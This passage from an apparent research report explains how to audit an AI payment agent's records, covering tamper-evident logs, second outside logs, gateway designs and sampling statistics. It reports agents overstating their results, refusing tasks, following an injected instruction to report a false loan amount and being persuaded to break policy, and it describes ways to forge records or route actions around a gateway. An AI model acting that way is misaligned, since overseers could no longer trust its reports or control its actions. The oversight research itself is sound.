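Someone at the bank later rewrites entry 2 to say that the employee also confirmed the new account. The new text doesn't produce b90, so anyone who recalculates the code will notice. If the forger replaces b90 too, entry 3 no longer produces 7d5. The forger therefore has to replace every later code, which a computer can do almost instantly. To detect this, an investigator needs a copy of 7d5 that the forger couldn't alter.

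A digital signature prevents an intruder without the bank's secret key from signing a rewritten log. The bank's software signs the code 7d5 with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The bank itself can still sign a rewritten log. To guard against this, an outside timestamping service can sign the latest code together with the time. The bank could then rewrite its log but could not get an old timestamp for the new version. This protects only what the service has already stamped. Racioppi (2026), whose *Mandato* design timestamps an agent's log in batches, acknowledges that an operator could suppress entries before the next timestamp.

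Cutting off the end of a log is also hard to detect, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) reports that a verification tool built for agents' logs initially accepted a log with its end missing. The tool had passed every earlier tampering test, but those tests had removed entries only from the middle.

Even with an outside timestamp, the chain secures only the first property in the table. If the harness leaves out a refused attempt to release the money, the chain still links the remaining entries. If the harness records that somebody phoned the printer, the chain protects that sentence whether or not it is true, as it did with aider's falsified logs. A signature identifies the key that signed an entry, but it doesn't show whether the key's holder had the authority to approve a payment. The chain also doesn't preserve the email or the tool results that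 a replay would need.

### A second account of the run

To find omissions and false entries, an investigator needs an account that the harness did not write. Dai and colleagues built one for their coding harnesses. A harness must call the model and act on other systems to do any work, so they placed logging software at those two points. The software stores every request to the model and every reply, along with each program that starts, each file that changes, and the exit code with which a program reports success or failure.

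Software then compares this outside log with the harness's record in both directions:

1. It splits the record into units, such as one piece of the model's text or the output of one tool.
2. It looks in the record for each unit of the outside log. A unit that is missing from the record is an omission.
3. It looks in the outside log for each unit of the record. A unit without a counterpart is invented or rewritten.

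A short list exempts text that a harness legitimately writes itself. At the bank, if the harness's log contained a message that someone had phoned the printer, and that message had never reached the model, step 3 would flag it. If the agent tried to release the money without approval and the harness dropped the attempt, step 2 would flag that.

The best evidence comes from the runs with GPT-5.5, because the researchers fixed every rule before those records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and step 3 flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Step 2 correctly reported missing messages in 15 of the 84, where SWE-agent had dropped calls. In an earlier set, Claude Sonnet 5 missed half of the alterations when it had only the records to read.

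On another set of records, from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations. The researchers had written the rules for splitting records into units without using this set, but they added some exemptions after reading it. The comparison flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exemptions they had named in advance, and one when it used the full list. A bank that adopted the method for a new harness should therefore expect many false alarms at first.

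Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules and the outside log and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the software checked only whether a sentence had ever occurred. The researchers changed the rule so that each genuine sentence could count only once, and the new rule caught all 50 attempts in the next round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness that the original rule had passed.

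In the hardest test, both the model and the record received a false test result. The outside log of programs had stored the real exit code, which revealed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. For the supplier payment, the equivalent would be a payments ledger entry that reached the investigator without passing through the harness.

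The method still misses some things. If the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, the outside log has only the tool's exit code. The comparison doesn't check the prompts the harness writes. A bank would also have to build and test its own logging for the supplier file and the payment software.

### When one owner keeps both accounts

The method assumes that whoever runs the outside log is honest. In the experiment, the database blocked the logging software from changing or deleting entries, but the database's owner could switch that protection off. If the bank owned both the harness and the outside log, it could alter both to match. The comparison would still help the bank detect faults in a vendor's harness, but a regulator would again have to trust the bank.

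An outside investigator therefore needs at least one account that the bank doesn't control. When the researchers used the model provider's copies instead of their own log, the comparison produced the same findings on all 84 records from the runs with GPT-5.5. To check the payment itself, the investigator would need the payment software vendor's log or the receiving bank's records. Regular outside timestamps are cheaper, but they cannot show whether the bank falsified both accounts at the time.

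### Proof of Execution

Another approach is to route every action through one gateway and treat it as valid only if the record shows that the gateway allowed it. Rhodes and Kang (2026) describe such a design in *Proof of Execution*. Both work for AlphaBitCore, the company that built the prototype. The design separates four roles. The planner, which includes the model, proposes actions. The gateway allows or refuses them. The effector is the only component that can make lasting changes, and the recorder signs and stores each event.

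Each execution consists of three parts, written (C, T, R):

- **The contract, C,** states on whose behalf the agent acts, what it may do, which policy applies and for how long. Its hash serves as its name, so nobody can change the terms without changing the name. The bank can revoke it.
- **The event stream, T,** contains the signed events and shows which event led to which. An event states what the agent did, under which contract and which gateway decision, and includes hashes of the input, the resulting change and the previous event.
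- **The replay context, R,** identifies the versions of the model, policy and tools, and holds random seeds and captured inputs such as the printer's email.

A validator, which is a program that anyone with the data and public keys can run, first checks that the three parts are well formed. For example, no event may come before its own cause. It then checks five invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every valid execution:

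1. **Authorised start (I₁).** The stream begins with one signed decision to allow the work, made while the contract was in force. Every effect follows from that decision.
2. **Authorised actions (I₂).** Every effect points to an earlier gateway decision that allowed that kind of action. The contract must still be in force when the effect occurs.
3. **No effect after a refusal (I₃).** Nothing that follows from a refused request may change anything.
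4. **Intact history (I₄).** The hashes link each event to the previous one, the recorder's signatures are valid, and the sequence numbers always increase.
5. **Matching context (I₅ₐ).** Each event's hash of its replay details matches the replay context.

In symbols, where WF means well formed:

PoE(C, T, R) = 1 if and only if WF ∧ I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ I₃ ∧ I₄ ∧ I₅ₐ

If everything holds, the gateway signs a certificate for the execution.

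The refusal branch shows that the validator can detect only what the stream records. Suppose the bank's contract does not let the agent create new suppliers, and the agent tries to create one. The gateway refuses, and the recorder stores the refusal. The agent may then ask staff for help, because asking changes nothing. If the stream shows a new supplier record that followed from the refused request, the third invariant fails and the bank gets no certificate. But if the agent created the supplier by another route that left no event, the stream would still look valid.

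Rhodes and Kang include this possibility in their main theorem. It limits the chance that an attacker can produce an execution that passes the checks but breaks one of the promised guarantees:

P(valid but in breach) ≤ P(broken cryptography) + ε(unrecorded effect) + ε(undeclared input) + ε(clock failure)

This assumes that the gateway's and recorder's secret keys are safe. With sound cryptography, the first term is negligible. The other three depend on how well the bank runs its systems, and Rhodes and Kang do not estimate them. If there were a 1% chance that a payment bypassed the recorder, the theorem could not guarantee a breach rate below 1%.

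The checks appear to add little delay, although the figures come from the company's own prototype on a single machine. They added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution, which lengthened a single action by 65.9%, from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but a batch of 50 parallel actions by only 4.4%, because the batch took longer to begin with. The validator also rejected every record in which the company had faked a bypass or altered an event. Rhodes and Kang say these results confirm that the mechanism works, not that it is secure, since the validator is designed to reject such records. Arslan points out that the prototype ran no language model and that the company did not test whether the order of events survives a crash.

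### Closing the routes around the gateway

The guarantee therefore depends on every effect passing through the gateway. Rhodes and Kang ensure this by giving the effector exclusive credentials, so the bank's systems accept changes from no other account. Before each change, the effector must send an event to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. If no other account can make changes and the effector always waits, every change has an earlier entry in the record. The guarantee would no longer hold if the password for the effector's account leaked.

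Racioppi uses the same principle in Mandato, where the tools accept connections only from the gateway's cryptographic identity. Even an agent under an attacker's control therefore cannot contact the payment software directly. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi gives a plan for testing it but no results.

Exclusive access is harder to arrange at a bank than in a prototype, because clerks also edit the supplier file and other software may release payments. If the clerks and other software keep their own access, some changes will not appear in the agent's record. To apply the rule on separate duties, the gateway needs a record of who last changed the account number, even if it was a clerk. The bank would have to send everyone's changes through the gateway or have the gateway read them from the supplier file.

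The recorder stores the event before the payment happens, so a crash in between could leave an entry for a payment that never took place. An investigator still has to check the payments ledger to confirm that the payment went through.

### Saving the record before the payment

Janus, a gateway that Arslan built as an independent researcher, is designed around the same ordering. It logs the agent's proposal and any answer from staff, then decides using only what the log contains. It releases the payment once the decision is in storage that survives a crash. Janus enforces this only when it sits between the agent and its tools. If developers build it into the agent's own software instead, a client that ignored a refusal could still pay.

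Arslan tested the ordering by killing the software at every transition between recorded states, 144 times in one arrangement and 81 in another. The software always recovered to the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. Another test killed and restarted the log-writing program 81,033 times without damaging the log. But when Arslan switched to a backup copy after a crash, the copy lacked one of 40 entries that the main system had confirmed.

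The most useful finding for the supplier payment was a fault in Janus itself. The agent could ask a person to approve an amount of 100, change the proposal to 1,000,000 before the person answered, and use the approval for the larger amount. The audit passed this because it checked each decision separately, and each was valid by itself. Arslan tied approvals to the exact proposal, then found and closed five ways around the fix. Likewise, an approval at the bank should cover the account number as well as the supplier and the amount.

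In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026), another independent researcher, addresses the narrower question of whether a decision is already durable when the software reports it. Beshane built a system that returns a signed receipt for each policy decision. The receipt identifies the request and its place in the log, and states whether the record is durable. If the approval software kept its receipts and the bank could not later produce a matching entry, an investigator would know that a record was missing.

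On one computer running four requests at a time, a receipt took about 0.14 milliseconds without waiting for durable storage and 16 milliseconds when it waited. That difference is large for a busy website but not for supplier payments, where waiting at each of the five steps would add up to 80 milliseconds. Receipts cannot stop the holder of the signing key from keeping two versions of the log and showing a different one to each auditor. To detect this, the auditors would have to compare the latest codes or use an outside witness.

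In all four designs with results, the builders did the testing themselves:

| Design | Builder | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Second writer | Dai and colleagues, at three universities | Altered records from five coding harnesses |
| Proof of Execution | Rhodes and Kang, at AlphaBitCore | Speed and faked attacks on one machine |
| Janus | Arslan, working alone | Crashes, tampering and invented loan applications |
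| Decision receipts | Beshane, working alone | Speed and recovery on one machine |

Nobody except Arslan has put Janus into use, and none of the other tests involved a working bank, insurer or hospital.

### Replaying a payment without paying twice

To replay what happened, an investigator needs the stored replies from the model and the tools. Running the agent again with the same email would test how it behaves now, and it might make different choices because a model's output varies. If the tools were live, it might also pay the printer a second time.

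*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tests a system that packages an agent's run for later replay. One replay mode uses stored model replies instead of live ones, and it made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios. However, only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the system did not yet substitute stored tool results, which matter more than model replies for a payment agent.

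In Janus, an auditor uses the stored facts to repeat the gateway's decisions, but not the model's. This is enough to check whether the gateway followed its policy, and it works even after the developer has retired the model. Proof of Execution aims to replay the whole execution, so the record must include every input that affected the result, but its validator cannot detect an undeclared input.

### What a valid authorisation leaves open

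If these methods work as intended, a record can show who allowed an action, under which rule, and in what order things happened. That would settle much of the regulator's inquiry into the supplier payment, but it would not show that the decision was right.

Suppose the bank's contract lets the agent edit the supplier file and release approved payments, and the gateway checks only those permissions. The £48,200 payment then satisfies all five invariants of Proof of Execution, although it breaks both of the bank's rules. The validator confirms only that the gateway made a decision, without checking whether its policy was right. To stop the payment, the gateway's policy would have to include a check of earlier steps and require independent confirmation. Rhodes and Kang accept that an execution can be valid but harmful if the contract authorises harmful actions.

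A gateway can also apply the right rule to wrong information. Arslan tested Janus on invented loan applications with a limit of €5,000. One application was for €40,000 but included an instruction to report €4,000, which the model followed. When Arslan replaced the model's decision with automatic approval, Janus correctly recorded the false amount, checked it against the limit and paid it.

Mandato's signed mandates list the tools an agent may use, the limits on each call, and the calls that need human confirmation. Racioppi says that such constraints "bound authority, not judgment". The record can therefore show that a manager allowed the agent to act without supervision, but other people have to decide whether that was sensible.

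The phone call needs its own evidence. A record from the bank's phone system could confirm that someone called the number on file before the payment, and the agent could not have written that record. It would not show what the two people said.

### Deleting data from a permanent record

These methods conflict with the need to delete data to protect privacy. In a hash chain, removing an old entry looks the same as tampering with it. Replay requires the full email and tool results, which are the parts most likely to contain personal data. Keeping a copy outside the bank's control prevents the bank from altering it, but also from deleting personal data in it.

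One solution is to keep the sensitive text in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. The bank can then delete the text without breaking the chain. If someone else kept a copy, the hash would show whether it was genuine. But, as Beshane warns, hashing does not hide data that is easy to guess. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer could hash them all and find the match within minutes. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing, provided it keeps that number secret and deletes it along with the text.

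Janus instead lets the operator encrypt a person's data and later destroy the key. The encrypted entry stays in the chain, but nobody can then read it or use it to repeat a decision. Arslan has not built a way to remove expired records altogether.

Confidentiality is easier to reconcile with checking, because an auditor may not need the whole record. If the bank arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree, it can prove that one entry belongs to a signed log without revealing the others. Beshane's software checked such a proof in about 4 microseconds. NovaFabric can remove secrets such as passwords and add a signed statement that it has done so. After Seyedkazemi Ardebili repaired its rules, NovaFabric removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine harmless lookalikes unchanged.

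An auditor who accepts that statement still has to trust whoever holds the signing key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that this person could sign a false record that no later check within NovaFabric would detect. The bank should therefore decide, before anything goes wrong, what it may delete, and keep the evidence for each payment until the period for disputes and inspections has passed.

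## What evaluators would need to measure

With this evidence, an evaluator can measure how often the agent breaks the bank's rules, as well as reconstruct a single bad payment. Her plan has to specify which payments count, which version of the agent made them and which rules apply. It also has to cover what the agent attempted, what the ledger finally showed, whether staff approvals were effective, and when to test again.

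### A claim that records can settle

Suppose the bank claims that somebody confirms every new account number before the agent pays it. Nobody can check this as it stands. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists four things to fix before anyone opens the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, and who writes each one
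- the rule for reaching a verdict

The bank could claim that the agent followed version 3 of the payment policy for every payment it released during one year to a supplier whose account details had changed. That version might require a call to the phone number on file after the change and before the release. Evaluators could determine whether the claim is true from the supplier file's change history, the phone system's log and the payments ledger, none of which the agent writes. The claim has to include rules about the order of steps, because a violation of those rules can't be detected from any single tool call.

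Zhao allows three verdicts. One proven violation contradicts the claim. The claim is supported only if evidence shows that the records include every such payment and that each one followed the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the evaluator names the record that would have settled it. A call missing from the phone log proves a violation only if the log is complete for that period.

Suppose the agent paid 120 changed accounts in the year. The phone log shows a proper call for 110 of them and no call for four. The other six were paid in a week for which the bank has lost the log. The four violations contradict the claim, and the failure rate is between 3.3% (4 of 120) and 8.3% (10 of 120). An evaluator who dropped the six would report 3.5% (4 of 114) and hide the lost log.

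Zhao illustrates the method with an invented case about emails but does not test it, so nobody knows yet how often real records would leave a claim undecidable.

### Which payments count

The population should include every chain that the agent started, including those that timed out and those the agent abandoned or passed to staff. An agent that changes the printer's account number and then crashes has left a dangerous entry in the supplier file, even though it has paid nobody.

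Leaving out incomplete work can also make an agent look better than it is. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes rules for testing agents that look for faults in a bank's credit models. Suppose such an agent has two faults to find. It finds one and returns an unusable answer for the other. Under the paper's rules, the unusable answer counts as a miss, so the agent has missed half the faults. If the evaluator excluded that answer, the agent would appear to have missed nothing.

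The evaluator can build her list of chains from incoming invoices, changes to the supplier file and payments in the ledger. She should not take it from the agent's log, because any payment missing from the log would also be missing from her sample.

### Which version made them, and when to test again

A failure rate applies only to the configuration in which it was measured. The bank therefore needs to store the model's name with each payment, along with the versions of the prompt, tool descriptions, permissions, gateway policy, approval screen and ledger software.

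*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) automates this for tests of agents in office software. Before a study begins, the system hashes the code, the software environment and the name of the requested model. It rejects a run if any of these has changed since. A bank could record such a hash with every payment and count failures separately for each hash.

The hash covers only the name of a hosted model, so the developer could alter the model without changing the hash. The bank can use its contract to ask for notice of changes to the model, and it can run the same few dozen test payments every night. A sudden shift in the results would suggest something has changed.

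Cartagena and Teixeira found that a few sentences in the system prompt can make an agent much less safe, so even small edits need testing. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a short set of tests after every change, and to restart the failure count after any change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or payment policy.

The bank should also test again, even if the configuration hasn't changed, when the mix of payments shifts, a new kind of fraud appears, staff begin to miss errors or the agent's log stops matching the ledger. US banks have to choose these triggers themselves because SR 26-2, the April 2026 supervisory guidance on model risk, excludes generative and agentic AI and leaves controls to each bank, as Ahmadi Achachlouei points out.

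### Attempts, refusals and effects

The evaluator needs separate counts of the forbidden actions the agent attempted, those the gateway blocked, and those that took effect. Suppose the agent tries to pay an unconfirmed account 30 times in a year. The gateway blocks 29 attempts, and one succeeds because the supplier has a duplicate record that the rule does not check.

The bank's losses come from the one payment that succeeded, but the 30 attempts show how much the bank depends on the gateway. If a software update disabled the rule, the bank should expect about 30 such payments to go through each year. If attempts rose after a change of prompt, the bank might also notice the problem before it lost any money.

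None of these counts should include the agent's own statements. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents claimed with what they had done in 119 research runs on tasks such as chip design. Only 16% to 29% of the improvements the agents claimed were real according to the logged results. Research leaves more room for optimism than paying an invoice, so these percentages won't carry over to the bank, but evaluators there should still credit a claim only if an executed action supports it.

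### The right account at the right moment

The evaluator has to compare each payment with the supplier file as it stood when the agent released the money. Suppose an employee approves a payment at 10:00, a clerk corrects the supplier's account number at 10:05, and the agent pays the old number at 10:10. The payment matches the file at approval but not at release. If the supplier changes its account again next month, even a payment that was correct when released will fail a comparison with the current file.

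Kadu and colleagues, who work at the company QpiAI, built tests around this problem. In one, an agent approves insurance claims. It reads the reimbursement limit, and the software then changes the limit while the agent fills in the form. The correct amount is:

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

For example, suppose a claim is for £5,000, the deductible is £500, and the limit falls from £4,000 to £3,000 after the agent first reads it. The agent should approve £3,000, but if it relies on the old limit, it will approve £4,000.

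In the other test, the agent books a clinic appointment whose location changes after the agent has seen it. The researchers varied what appeared on the screen just before the final step.

| Model and task | Nothing extra | Reminder with a link to the source | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, clinic | 0 of 16 correct | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5, insurance | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
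| Claude Sonnet 5, insurance | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, insurance | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus may have done better on insurance because those instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval. The samples are small, with one attempt per case and condition, and only the clinic result remains significant after correcting for all the study's tests. Even so, reminding the agent to check was far less effective in the clinic than showing it the value itself. The bank could do the same by showing its agent the current account number, and the date it last changed, immediately before each release.

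The scoring order that Kadu and colleagues use is also worth copying. They first check that a test ran as planned, for instance that the agent saw the old value before it changed, and then judge the result. This keeps a broken test from being counted as the agent's failure. For valid runs, they require the correct final record, a single submission, no damage to other records and a closing report that agrees with the database.

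Their checks are good but incomplete. Colleagues working only from the written rules corrupted 26 stored runs, and the system accepted none as clean. It caught 25 of 39 corrupted runs from an outside generator, while simple log checks caught four.

The receiving bank may return a payment days after the sending bank releases it. The evaluator should therefore judge compliance with the rules at the moment of release and the outcome after settlement.

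### Record coverage in both directions

Before relying on the agent's log, the evaluator should measure how well it matches the system of record. This takes two figures:

Effect coverage = effects with a matching log entry ÷ all effects in the system of record

Entry support = log entries with a matching effect ÷ all log entries that report an effect

Suppose the ledger has 1,000 payments from the agent's account, the log has 990 entries, and 985 of those entries match payments in the ledger. Effect coverage is 98.5% (985 of 1,000) and entry support is 99.5% (985 of 990). A single match rate would not distinguish the 15 payments with no matching log entry from the five logged payments that may never have happened.

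As Zhao notes, auditors already distinguish these two questions in company accounts. They call the first completeness and the second occurrence. Each gap needs investigation because it could have several causes. The agent may have made the 15 payments by an unlogged route, the harness may have lost the log entries, or a clerk may have used the agent's account. The five unsupported entries may be made up, or the software may have crashed after writing the log but before sending the money.

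The evaluator has to compare the account, amount and time of each payment as well as its number. If she compares only payment numbers, a log entry with the printer's old account will match a ledger payment to the new one. She should also check that her comparison detects mismatches. Dai and colleagues did this by comparing 199 unaltered records with the outside log of a different run, and their software flagged all 199.

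Neither measure covers refused attempts, because they leave no effect in the ledger. To find any that are missing from the log, the evaluator needs the model provider's copy of the agent's requests or a log kept outside the harness. She also cannot count an effect missing from both the log and the ledger, such as a payment through an account nobody told her about.

### Whether approvals work

Evaluators can't tell from a log of approvals whether reviewers read what they approved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, two companies that sell agents, told a US government consultation that users grow used to confirmation prompts and approve them without scrutiny. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, therefore treats human review as a control that needs its own validation.

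*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long approvals take, how often staff edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows what the action will affect. If approval is a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the bank's policy states.

Approval rates are easy to collect but ambiguous. If an employee approves 400 of an agent's payments in a row, the agent may have made no mistakes, or the employee may have stopped reading. A median approval time of four seconds would suggest that she had stopped reading.

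Planting errors gives clearer evidence, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends it. Each month, the bank could insert five payments with a wrong account number and see whether staff reject them. Its software would have to block these payments even if someone approved them.

This adds up to 60 planted errors a year. If staff catch 54, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. That is precise enough to detect serious neglect but not to show that staff catch nearly everything. The test may also make staff more alert, since planted errors could outnumber real ones. The catch rate could fall once the tests stop, which is a reason to keep running them.

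### How evaluators read chains now

Evaluators can use ledgers and phone logs to check automatically whether the agent followed the bank's two rules. Other questions, such as why the agent ignored a warning, require someone to read the chain. Evaluators have mostly developed their methods for doing this on benchmarks.

UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tests of nine models. Its staff first read a sample of failed attempts. They then measured the length and composition of all the transcripts, and used keyword searches and a language model to look for particular behaviours in some of them.

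In one evaluation, a model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. It often entered its refusal through the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The score alone would have suggested that the model lacked the skill. Similarly, an agent at a bank might commit few violations because it leaves difficult invoices unpaid, so the evaluator should count unfinished work too.

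The institute acknowledges that it had no strict protocol for the manual reading. It also had its language model read comments one at a time, without the tool calls around them, which would be a serious limitation in a payment chain.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, propose four principles:

1. Decide what the analysis should test: whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability will carry over to deployment, or whether the agent did something dangerous.
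2. Check that the log contains everything needed to answer the question.
3. Write precise rules for labelling behaviour, and compare automated labels with human ones on logs that played no part in writing the rules.
4. Measure how often each behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, and avoid causal claims without an experiment.

Thirteen models were tested on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, half of which turned out to be faulty: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original score had understated the agents' reliability by about half.

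These averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so the doubling comes almost entirely from removing tasks that nearly every agent failed. Because the researchers used low success rates to help find faults, they may have removed a few tasks that were merely hard, though they checked each one by hand.

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5, but the logs also showed that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often. That difference would matter to a bank whose agent reads emails from strangers.

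The second principle is harder to follow than it looks. Kirgis and colleagues used HAL's software to run and log their agents, and Liu later found that HAL's public airline records mixed the grader's actions with the agents' own.

### Judges that inspect what changed

An agent's log may look harmless even when the agent has caused harm. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared two judges that used the same language model and the same definitions of harm. One read only the log, while the other could inspect only the files and websites the agent had left behind.

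Both judges reached a verdict on 127 cases of real harm from three test environments:

| Who detected the harm | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both judges | 66 |
| Only the judge that inspected the environment | 33 |
| Only the judge that read the log | 10 |
| Neither | 18 |

Flagging a case when either judge objected caught 86% of the harms, compared with 60% for the log alone and 78% for the environment alone. The log was often necessary when the agent did something wrong without changing anything. It also helps with deletions, because the judge inspecting the environment could not always tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. For the same reason, a bank's evaluator would need a copy of the supplier file as it was before each payment.

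On 150 computer tasks, a single judge given both kinds of evidence investigated less than the judge without the log, averaging 12.6 tool calls per case compared with 24.1. It also detected fewer harms than the two separate judges combined, though the difference was only one or two cases in two of the three environments.

Judges that read the log may also be easier to mislead. In a small experiment, the researchers kept the agent's actions the same but added text to the task saying that those actions were authorised. The log judge caught four of six cases without the added text and one of six with it, while the other judge caught all six both times. The drop is not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the danger in the supplier payment case, where everything in the log looks like ordinary approved work.

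The extra detections came with more false alarms. On 86 harmless tasks, the log judge raised 6 and the combined method raised 15. At the combined method's rate, a bank with 40,000 harmless payments a year would have to investigate nearly 7,000 of them. Setia and colleagues don't recommend the method for continuous monitoring. They would run it once on a wide set of tests, find harms that the existing checks miss, and write a cheap fixed check for each. All three researchers work at Truth Audit Labs. They did not repeat the judgments to see whether the verdicts were stable.

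### How many payments to check

The rule that n clean checks give an upper limit of about 3/n comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n chains is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent chains without a failure | 95% upper bound |
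|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

An agent that handles 40,000 payments a year would need nine months to complete 30,000, with no failures and no change of configuration, and the evaluator would have to check every payment. For changed accounts alone, at 120 a year, reaching 30,000 of them would take 250 years.

Generating variations of the same test doesn't solve this, because the agent will probably handle 100 rewrites of one forged email the same way. Ahmadi Achachlouei therefore treats variants of one case as a cluster rather than as independent cases. For very rare kinds of payment, the bank has to rely on a fixed rule in its software and test that rule directly.

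When failures do occur, the evaluator can estimate their rate from a sample. Suppose 38,000 of the 40,000 chains are low-risk, such as matched invoices from long-standing suppliers. The other 2,000 involve new accounts, large amounts or mismatched invoices. She samples the two groups separately:

| Group | Chains | Checked | Violations found | Rate | Estimated violations in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
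| Low-risk | 38,000 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 190 |
| High-risk | 2,000 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 40 |
| Total | 40,000 | 1,000 | 14 | | 230 |

The estimated overall rate is 230 of 40,000, or 0.575%. The raw sample rate is 14 of 1,000, or 1.4%. It is more than twice as high because 60% of the sample came from a group that makes up 5% of the payments.

The estimate is still rough. Two violations in 400 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.06% to 1.8%, or roughly 20 to 680 violations among the low-risk payments. The evaluator should check more low-risk chains if she wants a more precise overall estimate, or more high-risk ones if she wants to find violations that the bank can fix, since each high-risk check is four times as likely to find a violation. Only 120 payments went to changed accounts, so she can check them all.

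### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a language model reads the chains, its mistakes distort the result. Suppose it catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean chains, and the true violation rate is 0.5%. The reported rate will be:

0.80 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5% ≈ 1.4%

The judge looks accurate, but clean chains are so common that its false positives make the violation rate appear nearly three times as high as it is. In 10,000 chains, it correctly flags 40 of the 50 violations and wrongly flags about 100 clean chains, which gives an apparent rate of about 1.4% when the true rate is 0.5%.

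*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works backwards from the reported rate, using a correction that epidemiologists developed in the 1970s for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both give the formula:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

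With the figures above, this is (1.395% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or 0.5%. The evaluator has to estimate the catch rate and the false-flag rate from chains that people have also labelled. When violations are rare, small errors in those estimates greatly change the calculated true rate. If the judge's false-flag rate is 1.2% instead of 1%, the same reported rate implies a true rate of only 0.25%. Measuring a 1% false-flag rate to within 0.2 points would take about 9,500 clean chains with human labels.

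*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge barely distinguishes violations from clean chains. The correction can also bias comparisons between two agents if the evaluator uses the same error rates for both. A judge that catches one model's mistakes may miss another's, so a bank that changes the agent's model should label a fresh set of chains.

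A more practical method is to have people review every flag. In the example, they would read about 140 chains and find the 40 real violations. They would also read a random sample of the unflagged chains to estimate how many violations the judge missed. If they read 3,000 and found none, the upper bound on the violation rate among the 9,860 unflagged chains would be 0.1%, or about ten missed violations.

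### Access, confidentiality and cost

An evaluator should draw the sample of live payments herself rather than rely on logs the bank has selected. In the Hugging Face investigation, the transcripts that OpenAI first selected were incomplete. The evaluator also needs read-only access to the ledger, supplier file and phone system, and the versions of the policy and software in force on the day of each payment.

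Ahmadi Achachlouei describes how banks usually keep checks on credit models independent. One group builds the model, a separate group validates it, and internal auditors check the validation. Likewise, the people who configure the payment agent should not choose the sample or decide which violations count. A regulator may also want an outsider to repeat part of the work, since all these groups have the same employer.

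Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. But removing the account numbers would make the supplier payment impossible to check. The bank could instead replace each number with a secret code that stays the same across all its records, so the evaluator could see that the email and the ledger contain the same new account without learning its number.

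The cost depends mainly on how much people have to read. Reading the sample of 1,000 chains would take 250 hours at 15 minutes each. Inspecting the environment with a language model cost Setia and colleagues about $0.51 per case with GPT-4.1 and $0.04 with a DeepSeek model. For 40,000 payments, that would come to roughly $20,000 or $1,400, not counting the work of connecting the judge to the bank's systems. Keeping a second log costs comparatively little. Dai and colleagues' log needed to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, though their own copy took up more space because two harnesses kept rewriting their files.

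Liability may be harder to resolve. An evaluator who declares the agent safe could face a claim after the next fraudulent payment, which gives her a reason to refuse the work or write a vague report. She can reduce this risk with a narrower finding that states which payments she checked, against which policy, and how many violations she found. Zhao stresses that such a finding doesn't decide legal compliance or liability. The contract would still have to settle who bears the loss if a planted error leads to a real payment, and whom she must tell if she discovers fraud.

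### What a bank can measure today

Most of the plan uses records that a bank already has or could start keeping without new research.

| Item | Can a bank measure it today? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Population of chains | Yes, from invoices, supplier changes and the ledger | Chains that left no trace outside the harness |
| Configuration | Mostly | A hosted model can change under the same name |
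| Whole-chain rules | Yes, if they concern order, amounts or who acted | Rules that require judgement, such as treating suppliers fairly |
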